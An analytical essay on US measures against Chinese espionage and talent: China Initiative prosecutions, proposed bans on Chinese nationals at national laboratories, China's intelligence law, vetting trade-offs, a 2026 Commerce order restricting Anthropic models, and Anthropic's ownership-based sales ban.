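The 88 per cent figure doesn't prove that prosecutors were biased. The programme pursued people who worked with Chinese institutions, and Beijing recruits heavily among the diaspora. Even if prosecutors had been perfectly fair, people of Chinese descent would probably have made up a much larger share of defendants than of the American population.

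It would be better to compare how often prosecutors charged people of Chinese descent and other people who hid similar ties to China, but nobody has a list of everyone who hid such ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) provides a very rough substitute. It identifies 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and estimates from family names that 28.5 per cent were Asian. If hidden Chinese posts were equally common among all these scientists, most of those who held one would not be Asian. However, writing a paper together is a much weaker tie than a paid post, and Chinese universities probably offered such posts mainly to people of Chinese descent.

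It would also help to know how the department treated scientists who hid German grants, for example. If it was more lenient with them, that would show that it treated China differently from Germany, which Beijing's conduct might justify, but not that it treated people differently because of their ancestry.

If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, more of their cases against that group should fail. Andrew Kim, a lawyer, studied Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100. According to MIT Technology Review, he found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the act and significantly less likely to be convicted. Bias among prosecutors would produce this pattern, but so would charging people who are in China, where American courts cannot try them.

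Guo and her colleagues found that 95 of the China Initiative's 148 defendants still faced charges, and that 71 of those were missing or beyond extradition. Courts had convicted 40 of the 53 whose cases had ended, or about three-quarters. Across the federal courts, about nine in ten defendants plead guilty. The programme's cases therefore failed more often than usual, but measuring the 40 convictions against all 148 defendants greatly overstates the failure rate.

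### Three professors

Gang Chen, a naturalised American citizen, had headed the mechanical engineering department at MIT. Federal agents arrested him on 14 January 2021, and a grand jury soon indicted him for failing to tell the Department of Energy about contracts, appointments and awards from Chinese bodies. Announcing the arrest, Lelling said that the allegations concerned not just greed but "loyalty to China". Prosecutors did not charge Chen with giving China secrets. MIT's president explained that much of the Chinese funding in question came from an agreement with MIT, not with Chen. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge, after Energy Department officials said that he had not been required to disclose the affiliations. By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

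Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, taught engineering at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. An FBI agent suspected him of spying and had him watched for nearly two years. The surveillance found no espionage, and prosecutors instead charged Hu with hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law may not fund joint work with China. He was the first academic charged under the initiative to stand trial, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. At trial, the agent admitted that he had wrongly told the university that Hu was connected to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu because the government had not shown that he meant to deceive NASA.

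Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, chaired Harvard's chemistry department. He joined the Thousand Talents Program, through which the Chinese government recruits scientists abroad, and signed a contract with Wuhan University of Technology worth up to $50,000 a month. Joining was legal, but Lieber misled federal investigators about it, left income off his tax returns and did not report a Chinese bank account. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts. The judge later sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody and six months of house arrest. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen.

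Neither the conviction of one white professor nor the 88 per cent figure is enough to prove whether the programme was biased. But the three cases ended differently because of what each man had done. Prosecutors could show that Lieber had taken cash and lied about it. Their evidence against Chen and Hu was mainly a list of Chinese ties, and a prosecutor had publicly treated Chen's ties as a sign of disloyalty.

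### The decision to end the programme

On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, announced that the initiative was "not the right approach". Olsen (2022), in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, gave three main reasons:

- Russia, Iran and North Korea were also becoming more aggressive, so the department needed a strategy that covered all of them.
- Prosecutions over research grants were frightening scientists and could drive talent away.
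- Grouping cases under China's name had fed "a harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for people with ties to China.

Olsen said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions, and he did not concede that it had been biased. He said its target was the Chinese government, the party and their agents, "not the Chinese people or those of Chinese descent". He also argued that losing people's trust had damaged security, because Beijing often preys on the same communities. In one case, he said, Chinese officials had a man's elderly father brought over to warn him that his family would suffer if he did not return to China. Someone in that position is less likely to call the FBI if he thinks it suspects him too.

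Olsen's new rules for research cases probably mattered more than the change of name. His division would supervise these cases and look for evidence that a scientist meant to deceive, that the omission was material, and that it had some link to national or economic security. Chen's prosecution would have had trouble meeting these conditions. Civil or administrative penalties could replace prosecution, and scientists who voluntarily corrected old forms would be less likely to face charges. But the rules did little for defendants already awaiting trial. WFDD (2022), an American public radio station, reported that Olsen still stood behind the pending cases.

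Holden Thorp, chief editor of the *Science* journals, was harsher. He wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that the programme had produced very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. The criticism is fair for the cases against professors but too sweeping for the programme as a whole. The department's list includes a married couple who stole research on childhood diseases from an Ohio hospital to sell in China, and both pleaded guilty.

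### Fear and departures among scientists

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023) measured the effect on scientists with a survey and publication records. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities answered the survey. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of these said they feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. Yet 89 per cent of respondents still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

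These figures probably overstate the fear. Xie and colleagues had no national list to sample from at random, so they asked professional associations to forward an invitation. The response rate is therefore unknown, and frightened scientists had more reason to reply. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose, and it was sent on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists had founded in response to Chen's arrest. The researchers warn of both problems, though they found similar results in two other surveys. Fear also had causes other than the initiative. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent cited government investigations and 65 per cent cited anti-Asian hatred and violence.

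Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving. Xie and colleagues used authors' surnames and affiliations to count scientists of Chinese descent who began publishing in the United States and later moved to China. The yearly total across all fields rose steadily, starting long before the initiative.

| Year | Moves from the United States to China | Change over three years |
|---|---|---|
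| 2012 | 490 | |
| 2015 | 715 | +46% |
| 2018 | 1,062 | +49% |
| 2021 | 1,490 | +40% |

More scientists left each year after 2018, but the percentage growth was no faster than before. China was also offering returning scientists prestige and well-funded laboratories throughout this period. But the pandemic made moving to China very difficult in 2020 and 2021, so one might have expected the numbers to fall without some new reason to leave. Stanford's centre on China's economy, SCCEI, gives a larger figure from the published version of the study, a 75 per cent rise in departures to all countries after 2018. Two-thirds of those who left went to China. Neither figure shows how many would have left without the China Initiative.

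Jia and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause, although they studied a related campaign. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 these inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent of the cases involved China. The researchers compared 35,140 life scientists who had collaborators in China to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries.

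After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 per cent fewer papers in medicine and the life sciences than expected from the comparison group's record, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 per cent. The decline began in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain all of it, and it was larger for Asian scientists. The study also found some signs that scientists with Chinese collaborators became more likely to leave the country. Since the NIH had contacted only a few hundred people, most of the loss must have come from scientists whom nobody had accused. Several scientists told the researchers they had become reluctant to start new projects with Chinese colleagues.

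### The defenders' reply and the case of Linwei Ding

Defenders of the initiative reply, correctly, that the theft was real. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of attempted economic espionage. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes how Chinese state-owned companies have used consulting firms and branches in the United States to hire people who pass on their employers' secrets.

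*Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 152 publicly reported cases. Where CSIS could identify those responsible, 45 per cent were employees of the Chinese military or government and 30 per cent were private Chinese citizens. A third of the cases involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. The survey supports the claim that Beijing spies on a large scale, but it also suggests that investigators who looked only at Chinese citizens would miss many of the spies.

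The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and permanent American resident, was a stronger case because the evidence concerned what he himself did. Ding worked on software for Google's AI supercomputers. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, during which a young Chinese technology company offered him a senior post. He later founded his own company in China and told potential backers that it could replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. While he was away promoting it, an intern used his identity card to make it seem he was in the office.

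In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took only three hours. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this for the period when Ding was copying the files. Ding applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government, but only later in 2023.

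The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Ding's known links were to Chinese companies, not to the state. Many people in Washington would answer that the Communist Party can make any Chinese company hand over what it has. A company deciding how to guard its files can reasonably worry about that, but it doesn't show what Ding knew or intended.

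On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because he thought that range did not reflect the seriousness of the theft, which he called a systematic and brazen attempt to take Google's property. The court could punish Ding for the theft without deciding that he had acted for Beijing.

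Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, two years after the China Initiative ended, so they evidently didn't need it to pursue theft of AI secrets. David Laufman, a former head of the Justice Department's counterintelligence section, told reporters in 2022 that China would remain a relentless threat, but that the department could make countering it a priority without an "inflammatory moniker".

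### Efforts to bring it back

Some members of Congress want the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" in the National Security Division, but the Senate did not take it up. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee told the department, in a report on its budget, to re-establish the China Initiative. Congress left that instruction out of the final spending agreement in January 2026.

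Chen and Hu were prosecuted because of the kind of evidence that prosecutors accepted, so naming the party instead of the country would not have helped them. Olsen's requirements on intent and materiality would matter more to a scientist in their position, but they are department policy rather than law, so a new attorney general could drop them or restart the programme without asking Congress.

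## Proposals to bar Chinese citizens from American AI work

The China Initiative prosecuted scientists for alleged wrongdoing, but some senators now want to bar Chinese citizens from the US government's own laboratories without any allegation against them. The best argument for this is that Beijing can coerce even honest scientists by threatening their parents, so supporting the ban doesn't require thinking badly of the people it would exclude.

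### The senators' letters and the GATE Act

The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons to batteries. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme that relies on them to speed up AI development. On 13 January 2026 eleven Republican senators, led by Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to deny Chinese nationals access to any laboratory's sites, information or technology. According to their letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026), about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval for such access in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting US permanent residents.

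The letter makes two different claims about Chinese nationals. In one passage the senators object to giving access to "Chinese nationals who will turn everything they know over to the CCP". This predicts the behaviour of thousands of individuals, and the senators offer no evidence for it. They may have meant only those who would betray secrets, but that would give no reason to ban the others, and they asked for a ban on all Chinese nationals. In another passage they argue that even scientists whom Beijing doesn't employ "can be compelled in one way or another" to reveal what they know. This claim is about a government's power, and it can be true even of a researcher who would hate to comply.

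The senators also argued that vetting can't solve the problem. They said the department's counterintelligence office has too many applicants to check, and that the Chinese government hides researchers' ties to the party. These are serious practical objections, though the department could address the first by hiring more investigators or admitting fewer people.

Cotton and Lee wrote to Wright again on 23 June. The press release, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026), calls the researchers thieves in its title. In the letter, the senators cite the department's figures for Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 cases of formal employment. The same person could appear under more than one heading, so adding the figures would not give a reliable total. The senators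 also cite more than 5,000 uses of the laboratories' shared facilities, some of them remote, though one person may have used them several times.

These figures show that many Chinese citizens work in the laboratories, but they aren't evidence of leaks. Neither letter names a case in which one of these workers passed on a laboratory's secrets. The senators apparently didn't know whether Chinese nationals had any access to export-controlled technology, since they asked the department about it in the June letter.

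They could have cited better evidence from *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by Strider Technologies, an American company that sells intelligence on economic espionage. The report identifies at least 162 scientists who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory and later returned to China. Some went on to help with military technology, including hypersonic missiles. Most of this was apparently legal, since scientists are free to take their skills home. But a government can reasonably decline to train a rival's weapons designers even if it doesn't suspect them of theft.

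Cotton and Lee had already proposed the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025), or GATE Act, in March 2025. The bill would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the national laboratories, including people who already have approval. It exempts American citizens and permanent residents. The Energy Secretary could also grant a waiver to an individual after consulting the department's intelligence office and a senior FBI official. The Secretary would have to certify that the benefits of admitting that person outweighed the risks, and explain the decision to six congressional committees within 30 days.

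The waiver makes the bill milder than the January letter, which mentions no exceptions, but an individual can get one only if a cabinet secretary vouches for her to Congress. The bill doesn't fit the argument about compulsion well. It exempts a permanent resident with parents in Shanghai, although Beijing can threaten those parents just as easily. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's AI files, was a permanent resident. Yet without a waiver, the bill would bar a Uyghur scientist who had won asylum in the United States but not yet permanent residence.

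In June, Lee's office said that Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking the bill. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, introduced a House version on 13 August. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) predicted broad support from both parties, but LegiScan's *GATE Act of 2026* (2026) lists a single Republican sponsor and no step beyond referral to the House science committee.

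### What the National Intelligence Law requires

In the June letter, Cotton and Lee added the legal argument that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand. If they are right, a Chinese researcher in Tennessee is legally required to spy if those services ask.

China's National Intelligence Law dates from June 2017. Its main duty is in Article 7, which Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates as requiring every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to demand that help. Tanner, a specialist in Chinese law enforcement, points out that the law never defines "intelligence". The law allows the authorities to detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work, without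 distinguishing obstruction from merely failing to help, and gives nobody an explicit right to refuse.

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 demands. It contains the words "according to law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals. Gu Bin, a Chinese law professor, has argued that intelligence work must be defensive and that the law therefore doesn't require citizens to spy on other countries. The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu concedes a duty to help and disputes only when the spying can begin. Tanner also rejects the defensive reading. He thinks an earlier counterespionage law already covered defence, and that the new one was meant to create duties to help gather intelligence. China Justice Observer, which summarises Chinese laws, notes that the agencies may work inside and outside China.

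The senators' claim that the duty covers Chinese citizens living abroad is defensible, and Carlsson (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from Sweden's national knowledge centre on China. But Chinese police can't arrest people in the United States. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), an American agency, made a narrower claim in a bulletin, that China's laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China, where the police can reach them. Some American commentary goes much further. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, describes Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens to steal secrets from the rest of the world. Article 7 doesn't order anyone to steal anything, although that might not reassure someone facing a state security officer.

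The dispute over wording may not matter much. Carlsson argues that the law changed little for Chinese citizens, because the state's power over them, rather than any statute, makes refusal difficult. Canada's intelligence service similarly says that the law "codifies existing practice" (Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*). If they are right, repealing Article 7 would make a Chinese engineer little safer to employ, and quoting it adds little to the case for excluding her.

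American law can also compel companies to help the intelligence agencies. Tanner says American companies have often challenged such demands in court, whereas the Chinese law provides no procedure for suspending an improper one. This makes a Chinese demand more dangerous, but we can't infer from it how many people abroad would comply. Many Chinese people break their country's law to read Wikipedia, and a researcher who lives out of reach of the police is freer to disobey, unless she has someone in China to protect.

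### Threats against people abroad

The evidence that Beijing threatens people abroad is strong. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical incidents of transnational repression, such as assaults, abductions and forced returns, between 2014 and 2024. It attributed 272, or 22 per cent, to China, more than to any other government. The count excludes threats to relatives, which leave less evidence and are probably much more common.

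In 2020 Zhihao Kong, a graduate student at Purdue University in Indiana, praised the Tiananmen protesters of 1989 online. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that state security officers then visited his parents in China, and that other Chinese students threatened to report him. Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America for its report *On My Campus, I Am Afraid* (2024). Nearly a third said officials had harassed their families. The sample was small and not random, so it can't show how common such threats are, but it does show that they aren't confined to famous dissidents.

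In these cases Beijing wanted to silence a critic. In Matthew Olsen's example, officials brought an elderly father to the United States because they wanted his son to return to China. Neither aim was to obtain secrets from a laboratory. In the best-known cases of technology theft, the thief apparently expected to gain something. Ding wanted to found a company, and the couple who stole from the Ohio hospital wanted to sell what they took. Threats may also have led to thefts that nobody discovered, and a government that uses a critic's parents against him could do the same to an engineer. The evidence shows that Beijing has the means to apply this kind of pressure and is willing to use them, but it doesn't show how often Beijing does so to obtain technology.

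The victims are often the Chinese citizens the senators want to exclude. Kong was in danger because he had criticised the party in public, so he seems unlikely to work for it willingly. If a researcher could lose her job or visa for reporting a threat, she has a strong reason to keep quiet and perhaps give the officers what they want. A laboratory that wants to hear about threats has to promise to help the people who report them, and keep that promise.

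Citizenship is also a poor measure of who is vulnerable. Carlsson argues that someone with relatives or property in China can be pressured whatever passport they hold. Gui Minhai, a Hong Kong bookseller with Swedish citizenship, disappeared from Thailand in 2015 and later turned up in Chinese custody. Chinese authorities claim that he has taken back his Chinese citizenship, which Sweden disputes. According to Carlsson, China's leaders decide who is Chinese by ethnicity and descent as well as by passport, so people of Chinese origin are more likely to face surveillance and pressure.

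A rule based strictly on who can be coerced would cover naturalised Americans with parents in China and exempt Chinese citizens who have nobody left there. It could easily turn into suspicion of everyone with Chinese ancestry, since most people with relatives in China have Chinese ancestors. Avoiding that requires assessing each person's ties and the secrets she could access in her job.

### How much a ban would add to vetting

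The senators think that vetting misses too many people. Whether that justifies a ban depends on how many people vetting misses and how many honest people a ban would exclude. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 16 of the 3,200 Chinese nationals in the January letter, or 0.5 per cent, would pass on secrets, willingly or under threat. Suppose also that vetting catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

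It then flags 172 people, of whom about 13 are real risks, and misses about three others. A flag is therefore weak evidence against anyone, because about 12 of every 13 flagged people would never have leaked anything. It is a reason to investigate people further or give them less sensitive work, but it would be wrong to treat them as spies.

A total ban would stop the three or so people whom vetting missed, but it would also exclude about 3,025 more innocent people. It does better than vetting only if one leak costs more than about 945 times the value of one researcher's work. If that work is worth $300,000 a year, which is also an invented figure, a leak would have to cost more than about $280 million.

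In general, let *p* be the share of people who would leak, *c* the share of those whom vetting catches, and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Assume that the laboratory excludes everyone it flags. The ban pays if the cost of a leak, measured in researchers' work, exceeds

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / *p*(1 − *c*).

The answer varies enormously with the rates, as these cases show. All of them keep the rate of false flags at 5 per cent.

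| People among 3,200 who would leak | Share that vetting catches | Leakers it misses | Extra innocent people a ban excludes | Cost of one leak at which a ban pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 | 3,036 | 3,795 |
| 16 | 80% | 3.2 | 3,025 | 945 |
| 16 | 20% | 12.8 | 3,025 | 236 |
| 160 | 80% | 32 | 2,888 | 90 |
| 160 | 20% | 128 | 2,888 | 23 |

If every Chinese national "will" hand over everything, *p* is 1 and the threshold falls to zero, because there are no innocent people to exclude. The January letter's most sweeping sentence therefore rules out by assumption the main harm of the proposed policy.

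Nobody knows the true rate. An updated version of the CSIS survey lists 224 instances of Chinese espionage across the United States from 2000 to early 2023, or about ten a year, so a figure of 16 leakers in the national laboratories alone may be too high. But the survey could include only cases that were detected and made public.

The rows with poor vetting deserve attention because vetting works best on people who already have something to hide, such as a secret contract or unexplained money. A researcher whom officials will threaten next year has a clean record today. This is a strong objection to relying on a single check before hiring, and a reason to repeat checks, limit what any one person can copy, and provide a safe way to report threats.

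How good a ban looks also depends on the alternative. Compared with no checks at all, a ban excludes 199 innocent people for every leaker it stops. Vetting provides most of the same benefit but excludes only about 12 innocent people for every leaker it catches. Someone who compares a ban only with doing nothing will therefore overrate it.

The example treats every job alike, but the cost of a leak varies even more than the rates do. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might well cost more than $280 million. The early release of battery research that was going to be published anyway would cost almost nothing. So the calculation can support strict exclusion from a few projects and still count heavily against a ban on 17 laboratories. It also omits leaks that a ban on Chinese citizens wouldn't prevent, including those from hacking and from recruited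 Americans, who appear regularly in the CSIS survey.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly imposed a much broader restriction on private AI work. Anthropic received a letter on 12 June covering its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

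The order applied to Chinese citizens on the same terms as other foreigners, such as Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the restricted group as "foreign persons". In export law that term excludes permanent residents and protected refugees, so by this account some Chinese citizens were still legally entitled to use the models. In practice they couldn't, because Anthropic had shut the models down for Americans too.

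The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the issue and that, according to the administration, Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Mayer Brown says officials feared that users could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen exposed only minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find.

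Restricting people by nationality was a poor way to contain the danger, whoever was right about it. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and the person best able to fix it might be a foreign engineer at Anthropic. One legal basis for the order concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that this concern had a factual basis, but said it was unprecedented to use it to restrict every foreign person in the world. The Commerce Department had also advised companies for years that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

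Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The people affected therefore had no stated reasons to contest. A foreign engineer couldn't have regained access by showing she was trustworthy, because nobody had questioned her trustworthiness.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with approved organisations and their foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Anthropic then restored access worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable was aligned with American interests.

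The episode lasted less than three weeks, but Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that a permanent rule of the same kind might make frontier models unprofitable to develop, and perhaps even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them at every major laboratory. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some officials had discussed a similar rule barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that companies' objections kept it out of an executive order on AI.

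### Vetting by access and ties

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* sets out the most detailed alternative. It starts from an old rule of export control, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Chip makers and defence contractors have long dealt with this rule through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what. The article proposes that AI companies adopt such plans and check people according to the harm their access could do:

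- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of lists of restricted persons.
- People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, would face a review of their foreign ties.
- The few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including the questions about foreign influence and money that the government asks when it grants security clearances.

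Companies would also log employees' queries to internal models and the outputs. Unlike an ordinary file store, a powerful model could produce controlled information that nobody had put there. Logging would apply to everyone, so it might catch an American selling secrets as well as a Chinese researcher under threat.

Vetting individuals fits the argument about coercion much better than a bar by citizenship does. A company can assess what a person could leak and whether anyone could coerce her, and it can move her to other work without accusing her of anything. The government might also help, since National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued a week before the order to Anthropic, offers AI companies assistance with vetting staff.

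Vetting researchers by their ties to China can still amount to a bar by citizenship. The article cites a rule for defence technology that counts regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals among its signs of risk. Nearly every Chinese researcher in America has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, including family. If a weekly phone call home counted against them, the review would flag almost all of them, and employers would learn very little from it. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone had requested information from a researcher, who was paying her, and whether officials had approached her family.

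California law requires employers to tell candidates about certain background investigations and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation, and that Congress override parts of the state law for some posts. But secret assessments can be wrong. An FBI agent told Anming Hu's university that he had ties to the Chinese military, which was false. A candidate who can't see the evidence should at least have an independent official who can see it and can reverse the recommendation.

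Even this proposal treats nationalities differently. Citizens of some partner countries can receive certain controlled technology without a licence, but Chinese citizens have no such exception, so an employer would have to apply for a licence for each one. The defence rules are stricter and generally deny licences for Chinese nationals, which would probably keep them out of tests designed to make a model give weapons advice. This would still bar people by citizenship, but only from a small set of tasks where a leak could do great harm, and the rest of the company's work would remain open to them.

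### Where researchers go, and Beijing's limits on leaving

The calculation for the national laboratories left out the likelihood that an excluded researcher will do her work somewhere else, perhaps in China, and counted the work as lost. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same argument about people who are refused federal research grants. A scientist whom the government turns down on security grounds still has her idea and knows that it was not rejected on its merits. Most such scientists will look for another respectable sponsor, but excluding them makes a rival government more likely to get both the scientist and the idea.

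The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of communism. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's ballistic missiles. Few researchers are as important as Qian, and he might have gone home anyway, but by treating him as a danger, the United States helped China gain the scientist who led its missile program.

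Foreign researchers matter a great deal to American AI. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites claims by the think tank MacroPolo that 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72 per cent of China-educated researchers now work at American institutions. The 72 per cent figure looks too high, given how many papers at these conferences now come from Chinese universities and companies.

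Chinese AI researchers who have built careers in the United States have mostly stayed. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. Despite the China Initiative and the pandemic, 87 were still at one in 2025. Because the study followed people with established careers, it doesn't show what younger researchers will choose.

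China also depends less on returning researchers than it once did. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever studied or worked at an American institution. Barring Chinese citizens from American laboratories would therefore not stop China from training AI researchers, though it could keep particular secrets from them.

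Chinese officials also worry about what these people might reveal. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports. Neither report shows how widely such limits apply. But if officials were sure that every Chinese engineer would hand over everything to the party, they would have less reason to worry about what engineers might tell Americans.

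## Restrictions on companies and institutions: Anthropic's ownership rule and the NeurIPS sanctions dispute

Wariness of a government is a better reason to restrict organisations than to restrict citizens. A government can own a company, give it orders or close it down, and people aren't born into a job the way most are born into a citizenship. But organisations act through people, so a rule about organisations can still affect individuals. Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned customers and a short-lived rule at NeurIPS, the AI research conference, affected individuals to very different degrees.

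### The majority-ownership test

Anthropic already refused to sell its models in China before 2025. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that companies based in Russia, Iran and North Korea couldn't buy them either. Some Chinese companies got round the ban through foreign subsidiaries, and on 4 September 2025 Anthropic tried to stop this. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a restricted region, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the Financial Times said the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

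Indirect ownership can be hard to measure. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. The Beijing company has a claim on only 36 per cent of the Singapore firm's profits, but it can choose both companies' boards. Anthropic didn't say whether the share of profits or control of the boards matters, though its emphasis on control suggests that the ban covers the Singapore firm. Majority ownership is only one example of control, so a smaller stake with special voting rights might also count.

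The rule depends on where a company's owners are headquartered, not on its employees' citizenship. A Chinese citizen at a Canadian bank in Toronto can use Claude at work, but a Canadian in a Chinese company's Toronto office can't. A Singapore company founded and owned by a Chinese citizen has no parent company in China, so the 50 per cent clause doesn't apply to it. The rule therefore does much better on the test of target than the senators' proposed ban on Chinese nationals.

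### What Chinese authorities can demand of a company

Anthropic argued that the law can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It didn't cite a statute, but could have cited China's National Intelligence Law or its Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security.

The argument about coercion is stronger for Chinese companies than it was for a researcher in Tennessee. A Chinese company has offices, licences and bank accounts that officials in China can reach, and it can give orders to its foreign subsidiaries. Even moving abroad may not free a company from Beijing's control. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but when the American company Meta agreed to buy it, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine the deal.

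Beijing's power to compel a Chinese-owned customer doesn't by itself show how much harm that customer could do. Customers receive Claude's answers but not the model itself, so officials who took everything a customer had would still not have Claude. Anthropic worried more specifically that such companies would build applications that ended up serving China's military and intelligence services, or would use distillation to improve their own models. It gave no example of either in the announcement. It added that these companies could use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries, a commercial concern it would have even if Beijing had no power over the companies.

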